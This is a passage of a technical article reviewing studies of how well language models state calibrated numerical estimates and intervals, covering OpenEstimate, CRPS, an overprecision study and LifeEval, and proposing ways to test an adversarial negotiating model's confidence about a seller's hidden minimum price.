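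Most models' average errors were no better than the five-sample baseline's, and some were significantly worse. The table shows the paper's win rate for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is the share of questions on which the model's error is smaller than the baseline's.

| Samples in the baseline | Salaries | Funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
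| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models' estimates are worth about five samples, but the figure varies widely by subject. o4-mini's win rate falls below half somewhere between 10 and 20 samples on health, but is already below half at five on salaries. The test is small, however. The salary percentages correspond to 46 questions (17 wins out of 46 is 37.0%), although the paper lists only 43, and the Wilson interval for 17 out of 46 runs from 25% to 51%. Of the three five-sample results, only the health result is clearly different from half.

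On funding, the win rate hardly changes as the baseline gets more samples. One likely reason is that a few companies raise far more money than the rest, so even the average of 30 companies is a poor estimate. Salaries vary much less, and the average of five job listings is already a good estimate. Because the baseline is easier to beat in some subjects than in others, the difference between 37.0% and 74.3% doesn't establish that o4-mini knows more about health than about pay.

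Average error and win rate can disagree because the win rate ignores the size of an error. Suppose the baseline is off by 10 on each of ten questions. A model that is off by 5 on eight of them and by 60 on the other two has a win rate of 80%, but its average error is 16, or 1.6 times the baseline's. A model that is off by 11 on eight questions and by 1 on the other two has a win rate of only 20%, but its average error is 9, or 0.9 times the baseline's. Renda and colleagues found the first pattern, with models that often beat the baseline but had larger errors on average. A buyer who negotiates once for a house should care more about the average error, since one large mistake could be very expensive.

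A tester who copies the baseline should check the units. For quantities other than proportions, the baseline starts from a normal distribution centred on zero with a variance of 100,000 (a standard deviation of 316) and updates it with the samples. This starting distribution has almost no effect when salaries are in thousands of dollars, but it would pull the estimate close to zero if they were in dollars. If five salaries averaged 80,000 dollars and salaries had a standard deviation of 20,000, the baseline's estimate would be about 100 dollars. The baseline does well on salaries, so the benchmark presumably avoids this problem, but the plain average of the samples is safer.

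### Adding samples to the model's estimate

A model's estimate may be useful even if it is no better than five samples, because the tester can combine it with the samples. For normal distributions, the combined estimate weights each source by one over its variance. Suppose the model estimates an average weight of 80 kg with a standard deviation of 6, and five people average 90 kg with a standard error of 9. The combined estimate is 83.1 kg. If the model had given a standard deviation of 2, the combined estimate would be 80.5 kg, and the sample would barely have changed it. An overconfident adversary that updated its beliefs this way would give too little weight to the clues in a conversation.

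Combining o4-mini's distributions with five samples beat the samples alone about 70% of the time in each of the three subjects. With 30 samples, the figure was 70.5% for salaries, 81.6% for funding and 50.4% for health.

Even a bad estimate can win half the time, so these win rates are less impressive than they look. Suppose the true average is 100, the model estimates 130, and adding that estimate moves the samples' average slightly towards 130. This helps when the samples' average is below 100, which is about half the time if their errors are symmetric, and also when it is above 130. The 50.4% for health is therefore about what an estimate far from the truth would achieve. A win may also be tiny, so the average reduction in error would be a better measure of the benefit.

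### The continuous ranked probability score

The error ratio and the win rate use only the mean of the model's distribution. To grade the whole distribution, Renda and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the model gives to the quantity being at most x. As x increases, F(x) rises from 0 to 1. For a forecaster who knew the true value y, it would jump from 0 to 1 at y. The CRPS squares the gap between the two curves at every x and adds up the results:

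CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the model gives a single number with complete certainty, the gap is 1 everywhere between that number and the truth, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. Bracher and colleagues show that their weighted interval score approaches the CRPS when the forecaster gives many intervals at evenly spaced levels.

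The CRPS penalizes overconfidence less than the 80% interval score does. The table compares the expected scores under both rules for beliefs about the bicycle seller's minimum price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100 dollars.

| Belief about the minimum | Expected CRPS | Expected 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 60 to 100 | 6.7 | 36 |
| Evenly spread from 75 to 85 | 8.5 | 72 |
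| Evenly spread from 20 to 140 | 11.1 | 96 |
| Exactly 80 | 10.0 | 100 |

The belief from 75 to 85 doubles the interval score but raises the CRPS by only 28%, because the CRPS averages over all confidence levels, including low ones, where the penalty for a narrow interval is small. Complete certainty about 80 also scores better than the widest belief on the CRPS, but worse on the interval score. A tester studying 80% intervals should therefore calculate the interval score as well, which requires no further answers from the model.

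The CRPS is in the units of the quantity, so the paper again divides it by the five-sample baseline's score. A ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

| Model | Salaries | Funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.76 |
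| Llama-3-8B | 10.56 | 2.74 | 19.17 |

Only one of the eighteen ratios is below 1. On health questions, o4-mini had a smaller error than the baseline 74.3% of the time, yet its CRPS was 17% worse. Llama-3-8B's very large ratios come at least partly from confusion about units, so Renda and colleagues left the model out of their other analyses.

The paper presents these ratios as a measure of calibration, but a poor CRPS can also come from a distribution that accurately reflects the model's uncertainty but is centered on a bad estimate. Developers can also use CRPS in training. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) samples several answers to each question, treats them as a distribution and rewards the model for a low CRPS. The trained models' distributions were better calibrated.

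### Too high and too narrow

To check calibration more directly, Renda and colleagues divide each stated distribution into quarters of equal probability. The true value should fall in each quarter 25% of the time. For every model, it fell in the lowest quarter more often than that, so the models tended to overestimate. On funding, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, so the models' central 50% intervals, which consist of the two middle quarters, contained the true value less than 50% of the time.

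The results in standard deviations say more about 80% intervals. Under a normal distribution, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the model's mean. For the best models, it took about two on salaries and health and about three on funding. Their 80% intervals would thus need to be roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as wide. (A figure caption in the paper gives the range as 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, so these multipliers are approximate.)

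A model's stated uncertainty only sometimes indicated how accurate its answers were. Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by standard deviation and by error, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The rankings agreed well on health but not reliably on salaries or funding.

Even the result for health may not show that models' stated uncertainty reflects how likely they are to be wrong. The health questions cover 14 measurements, while the salary questions all concern pay. Cholesterol levels run into the hundreds, so both the errors and the stated standard deviations will usually be larger for cholesterol than for a disease rate between 0 and 1. Unless the analysis first puts the measurements on a common scale, this difference alone will make the rankings of errors and standard deviations agree. A tester can avoid this by dividing both the error and the standard deviation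 by the baseline's error for the same question.

Changing the prompt made little difference to accuracy. OpenEstimate tested o4-mini and GPT-4o with different system prompts and different settings for reasoning effort or randomness, and none of these had much effect on calibration either. Calibration depended more on whether the models were asked for the distribution's parameters directly, a mean and standard deviation, or five quantiles from the 5% to the 95%. Asking for parameters directly gave the best calibration for o4-mini, and asking for quantiles gave the best for GPT-4o.

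In both cases, the best method produced the widest distributions. It may have helped only because the models were overconfident, and it could worsen an underconfident model's calibration. A tester should therefore try more than one format on the model being tested. OpenEstimate's results are also a poor guide to current models, because it tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

### Hidden quantities and units of evidence for adversaries

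Someone testing an adversary can use the same method to make new hidden quantities from any table of real records. For example, a wholesaler's private sales records could supply the average discount that small bakeries accepted on winter orders over 500 dollars. One party in a simulated negotiation would know this figure, and the adversary would try to estimate it. The tester can draw new conditions for every test, and so can safely publish old questions. If the records are public, the tester also has to keep the adversary from downloading them.

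The five-sample yardstick needs to change when the hidden quantity belongs to one person. Other sellers' minimums help a buyer estimate the average minimum, but if minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100 dollars, a buyer who knows the average is exactly 80 will still misjudge a single seller's minimum by 10 dollars on average. A noisy observation of that seller's own minimum is a better unit of evidence. In the study of disguised costs, each new prompt with a fresh secret gave the attacker an observation of this kind.

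Suppose each look is the true minimum plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. One look is off by 8 dollars on average, and the average of n independent looks is off by 8/√n dollars. If an adversary's estimates after a conversation are off by 4 dollars on average, the conversation was as informative as (8/4)², or four, looks.

The tester can convert the adversary's stated uncertainty into the same unit. Statisticians do this for medical experts, and *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* recommends showing experts how many observations their opinion is equivalent to. For a beta distribution, *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* gives this number as the sum of the distribution's two parameters. If a model gives a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 15, its uncertainty is equivalent to having data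 on 20 people.

An 80% interval from n looks extends 1.28 × 10/√n dollars on each side. If the adversary's intervals extend only 3.20 dollars on each side, they are as narrow as intervals from 16 looks, although its estimates are only as accurate as estimates from four. The intervals are then half as wide as they should be, and if the errors follow a normal curve, they contain the true value 48% of the time.

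## Asking for an interval or asking for a probability: LifeEval and the overprecision study

There are two ways to ask a model for its confidence about a hidden number. An interval question asks for a range that contains the number with a given probability, as in "give a range that you are 80% sure contains the seller's minimum". A probability question asks how likely the number is to fall in a given range, as in "how likely is it that the seller's minimum lies between 64 and 96 dollars?" A model that answers "64 to 96" to the first question should answer "80%" to the second.

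People are often much more overconfident when they choose a range themselves than when they estimate the probability that a given range contains the answer. LifeEval and the overprecision study each tested language models with only one of these formats, on ordinary questions with no adversary, so neither can show whether models have the same inconsistency.

### People's ranges and people's probabilities

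The classic result on human ranges comes from Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969, put online by its publisher in 2013). According to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), each participant gave a lower and an upper quartile instead of stating a range directly, and the tester took the range between them as a 50% interval. These intervals contained the truth only about a third of the time.

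Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for high and low estimates of facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. The correct answers fell inside the ranges far less often than people expected. When people chose between two possible answers instead, they were much less overconfident.

The wording of the interval question also matters. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman found more overconfidence when people gave a single 80% range than when they gave two separate bounds, each with 90% confidence. In one comparison, the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, and the ranges built from separate bounds contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman attribute the difference to people thinking of more evidence when they consider each bound separately. That is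 another reason to ask an adversary for its 10% and 90% quantiles.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) compared asking people for an interval with asking them for a probability, using the same ranges. Twenty people gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges each at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. Another twenty people judged how likely each of these ranges was to contain the true population.

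Both groups were assessed on the same ranges, so coverage was the same. The nominal levels averaged 75%, while the published test statistics imply that the judges' probabilities averaged about 59%. The judges were about 10 points too confident, so the ranges contained the truth roughly half the time, and the people who produced them were overconfident by about 26 points. When the judges later produced their own ranges, they were about as overconfident as the first group, so the difference between the groups doesn't come from one being more careful.

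*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two more experiments, in which judging the ranges "almost abolished" the overconfidence. Teigen and Jørgensen had people judge ranges they had produced themselves, so their result can't be due to people trusting a stranger's range less than their own. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people who had just given 90% intervals estimated that these would contain the truth much less often, for example 50% of the time.

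Hansson and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of examples people can recall. Suppose a buyer remembers three sellers' minimums and gives the lowest and highest of them as a 100% range. A new seller's minimum is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so the range misses half the time. In general, a range from the lowest to the highest of n remembered cases contains a new one with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the buyer is instead given a range and estimates its probability from the share of the three remembered minimums inside it, the estimate is crude but correct on average.

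This explanation works only if the judge and the person who produced the range remember different cases. If both recall the same three sellers, the judge will find all three inside the range and call it certain to contain the true value. A language model judging its own range may recall the same cases both times, so the human result may not apply to it.

Some formats combine the two questions. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a range without being assigned a confidence level, then rated their confidence in it. The resulting 80% intervals contained the answer 68.1% of the time, better than in earlier studies. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran divided all the possible values into ranges and had people assign each range a probability, so that the probabilities added up to 100%. Intervals built from these probabilities contained the answer more often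 than people's 90% intervals or the intervals between their 5% and 95% quantiles, but this may be only because they were wider.

### Five confidence levels with almost the same coverage

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asks language models only for intervals. Its 6,926 questions have numerical answers and come from company reports, medical exams and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One question asks how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine are recommended, and the answer is 3.

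The study has three phases. In the generation phase, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave a lower and an upper bound for every question, five times at each of five nominal confidence levels. Some prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the refinement phase, Bahaj and colleagues combined several of a model's intervals for a question, or showed them to the model and asked for a better one. In the evaluation phase, they measured coverage and checked whether intervals widened as the confidence level rose.

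| Model and questions | Coverage at 60% | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, company reports | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine | 49.4% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, company reports | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
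| GPT-4o-mini with reasoning, MMLU | 81.2% | 80.9% | 79.6% |

Coverage hardly depended on the requested level. In the last row, GPT-4o-mini looks almost perfectly calibrated at 80%, but its 60% intervals contain the answer 21 points too often and its 95% intervals 15 points too rarely. The model evidently gave similar intervals whatever level was requested, and these happened to suit the 80% level on these questions. Testing a second level would expose this problem, which a test of 80% intervals alone would miss.

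Missing information may partly explain the very low coverage on company reports. As the paper presents it, the prompt includes the question but not the report, and Bahaj and colleagues kept only answers without units. A model can't know a little-known company's figures from memory, or whether the answer is in thousands or millions. Still, a calibrated model would have given very wide ranges.

The prompt's wording may also have confused the models. In the appendix, it gives the chance that the truth lies below the lower bound as 100 − c/2 per cent, where c is the nominal level. For an 80% interval this is 60%, instead of the correct (100 − 80)/2, or 10%. This could be a misprint. The same instruction also asks for 80% certainty that the answer lies between the bounds. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was just as flat in FermiEval, which used a different prompt, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole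 explanation.

Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the confidence level and the width of the interval, with values from −0.009 to 0.012 for the standard prompts. This is much weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the answers range from single digits to trillions and a few enormous intervals dominate the calculation. Suppose one question in a thousand has intervals so wide that the rest are negligible. Even if the interval for every question doubled in width from the 60% level to the 95% level, the correlation would be only about 0.007. A tester should compare widths within each question, for example by dividing the width of the 95% interval by that of the 60% interval.

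The widths did vary with the subject. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step, the average width of its intervals, as a fraction of their larger bound, was about a quarter on MMLU, two-fifths in medicine and three-fifths on company reports. The model gave wider ranges on harder subjects, but did not widen them nearly enough, since coverage still fell from 80% on MMLU to 20% on company reports.

It may be only older and smaller models that ignore the confidence level, because the newer models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals as the level rose. Overconfidence has been more persistent. Hobor and colleagues still found it in newer models, though the most recent models in Vivalt's study came close to 80% coverage.

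### Averaging, merging and revising intervals

Refinement seldom helped. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage, averaged over the five levels, for intervals from the standard prompt without step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | Company reports | Medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Lowest to highest bound of three | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
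| Lowest to highest bound of nine, at mixed levels | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's choice among three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's new interval after seeing three | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

Averaging the bounds can lower coverage because one bad answer can pull the average interval away from several good ones. Suppose the model answers "2 to 4" twice and "20 to 30" once for the vaccine doses. The average is 8 to 12.7, which misses the correct answer of 3. Taking the median of each bound would give 2 to 4, which includes 3.

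Merging the intervals into one range can only raise coverage. Bahaj and colleagues report no interval scores, so it isn't clear whether the added coverage justified the added width. The size of the gain shows that the model's intervals varied between attempts, and the repeated-query repair proposed with FermiEval depends on that variation.

For the last two rows, the prompt presented the earlier intervals as answers from a group of people. Psychologists have found that people's estimates improve when they see other people's answers. GPT-4o-mini's choices were about as good as a single interval, but its new intervals had 3 to 9 points less coverage. Asking an adversary to reconsider its range could therefore make it more overconfident, at least with a model of this kind.

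### A true probability for every answer

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used probability questions. Each question in its test, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within a given radius of the truth. For a man who has reached 25 and a radius of 5 years, a model might guess 78 with a confidence of 35%. The tester sets the width of the range, so the model chooses only the middle of the range. LifeEval has 808 questions, with radii of 1, 5, 10 and 20 years.

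The person is hypothetical, so there is no actual death to compare with the guess. Michael and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the guess is close enough, using a US government life table for 2022. The table gives the chance of dying at each age for people who reach that age. For a guess k and a radius r, the probability is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives from the current age to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of then dying at that age. Suppose a woman has reached 90, and the chances of dying at 90, 91 and 92 are 16%, 18% and 20%. A guess of 91 with a radius of 1 year covers all three ages, so its probability is

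0.16 + (0.84 × 0.18) + (0.84 × 0.82 × 0.20) = 0.449

If the model states a confidence of 60%, it is about 15 points overconfident on this question. With a real woman, the tester would learn only whether she died at one of those ages, and either outcome is compatible with both 45% and 60%. Calculating the probability removes the luck of individual outcomes, but it doesn't make the 808 answers independent, because a single wrong belief about life expectancy can affect them all.

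Calculating the probabilities from the table also means assuming that the death rates of 2022 will continue, but a man of 25 will live most of his life under later rates. A model's answer may reasonably differ if it allows for medical progress, especially for young people.

A tester of adversaries can use the same method when the hidden numbers come from a known distribution. If sellers' minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100 dollars and the conversation contains no clues, the true probability that a seller's minimum is between 76 and 84 dollars is 20%, and no seller has to reveal theirs. In TERMS-Bench, the seller follows known rules, so the tester could calculate the probability of any range from the prices the buyer has seen. The comparison is fair only if the adversary also knows the distribution, or could reasonably be expected to.

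### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The first five in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | True probability of its guesses | Stated confidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
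| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

The best possible guesses would have an average probability of 56.8% of being right, and every model except the smaller Llama came within 4 points of that. The models were therefore about equally good at guessing when people die, but differed greatly in the confidence they reported in their guesses.

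The hard-easy slope measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability of the best possible guess. For a model that guesses well, the slope is near 0 if its confidence follows the true probability and near 1 if its confidence stays the same. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. GPT-4o-mini had a similar fault on interval questions, where its ranges hardly changed with the confidence level.

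The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a radius of 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%. For a radius of 20 years, it was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the hard-easy effect. If the averages between these two points lie on a straight line, the models' average confidence would be about 74% for a range with a true probability of 80%. They would be overconfident when the true probability is below about 66% and underconfident when it is higher.

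Random error alone would produce some of this effect. When the true probability is 10%, a mistaken answer has far more room to be too high than too low, and at 92% the reverse is true. Michael and colleagues give a related explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. But their test avoids grouping questions by how they turned out, because the life table determines the difficulty before the model answers.

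The study also included five ordinary question sets. Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79% across all six sets, although their results for the separate sets imply lower averages for both. On 86 logic questions from a law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 4 got 45% right with an average confidence of 71%, while o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore looked overconfident and o3 underconfident on the same questions. A tester who draws only difficult sellers, or only easy ones, could similarly misjudge an adversary's calibration.

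The reasoning models may have done well on LifeEval partly by recalling the life table. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' explanations for signs of recall, and it found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and 50% of o3's. The hard-easy effect remained in answers with no such evidence, but each of the three models gave only 35 to 45 of these. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a more convincing case of good judgement, since only one of its 751 answers showed strong evidence of recall and its confidence was still close to the true probabilities.

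Comparing these results with those of Bahaj and colleagues can't show how much the question format affects overconfidence, because the models and the questions also differ. GPT-4o was overconfident by 5 points on LifeEval, while GPT-4o-mini's 80% intervals fell about 19 points short of 80% coverage in medicine. Measuring the effect of format would require asking one model for both intervals and probabilities about the same set of hidden quantities.

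### Asking an adversary both questions

Suppose the buyer's model has negotiated with 100 bicycle sellers whose minimum prices the tester knows. The tester stops each conversation just before the final offer and makes several copies, so that the model's answer in one copy can't influence its answers in the others.

1. In one copy, ask for the 10% and 90% quantiles of the seller's minimum. These are the bounds of the stated interval.
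2. In another copy, which doesn't contain that answer, ask how likely the minimum is to lie in the same range.
3. In further copies, ask about ranges half as wide and twice as wide with the same middle. A sensible model will give a lower probability for the narrow range and a higher one for the wide range, and the tester can check this without knowing the minimum.
4. Compare the nominal level, the average probability from step 2 and the coverage of the stated intervals.

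The order of the questions matters because a model that can see its own 80% interval may just repeat "80%". The tester can check for this by also running a version where the earlier answer is visible.

The ranges must not give away the answer. Bahaj and colleagues added hints meant to mislead the models, such as a range supposedly from a textbook. But they generated these ranges around the correct answer, and GPT-4o-mini's coverage on company reports rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. A tester who always asked about ranges centred on the seller's true minimum would leak that minimum in the same way. Taking the ranges from the model's own answers avoids this.

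The results split the shortfall in coverage into two parts:

80% − coverage = (80% − average judged probability) + (average judged probability − coverage)

Suppose a model's 80% intervals contain the true value 55% of the time, and the model, when asked for the probability that each interval contains it, answers 60% on average. Of the 25-point shortfall, 20 points come from the inconsistency between the two formats and 5 from overconfidence that remains when the model judges the interval. If the average answer is 80% instead, the two formats agree and all 25 points are overconfidence, so asking for a probability instead of an interval won't reduce it. In Hansson and colleagues' experiment, about 16 points came from inconsistency and about 10 from the remaining overconfidence.

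The tester can measure the inconsistency more precisely than the coverage. If the judged probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 100 sellers has a standard error of 1.5 points. The standard error of the coverage is 5 points, because each interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

To look for a hard-easy effect, the tester can also ask the model for a best guess and the probability that it is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 dollars of the minimum. If minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100 dollars and the model knows only this, a guess of 80 has a 5%, 25%, 50% and 100% chance of being within those distances. A model that answered "80%" each time would be 75 points overconfident at the smallest distance and 20 points underconfident at the largest.

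If the judged probabilities are more accurate than the stated level, the tester can use them to correct the intervals. Suppose the model gives "76 to 84" as its 80% interval but then gives that range only a 50% chance of containing the minimum. For a normal distribution, an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% one, so the corrected interval is 72.4 to 87.6. For a uniform distribution, the factor is 1.6 and the corrected interval is 73.6 to 86.4. The tester should use one group of sellers to choose between such rules, then compare the coverage and interval scores of the original and corrected intervals on another group.
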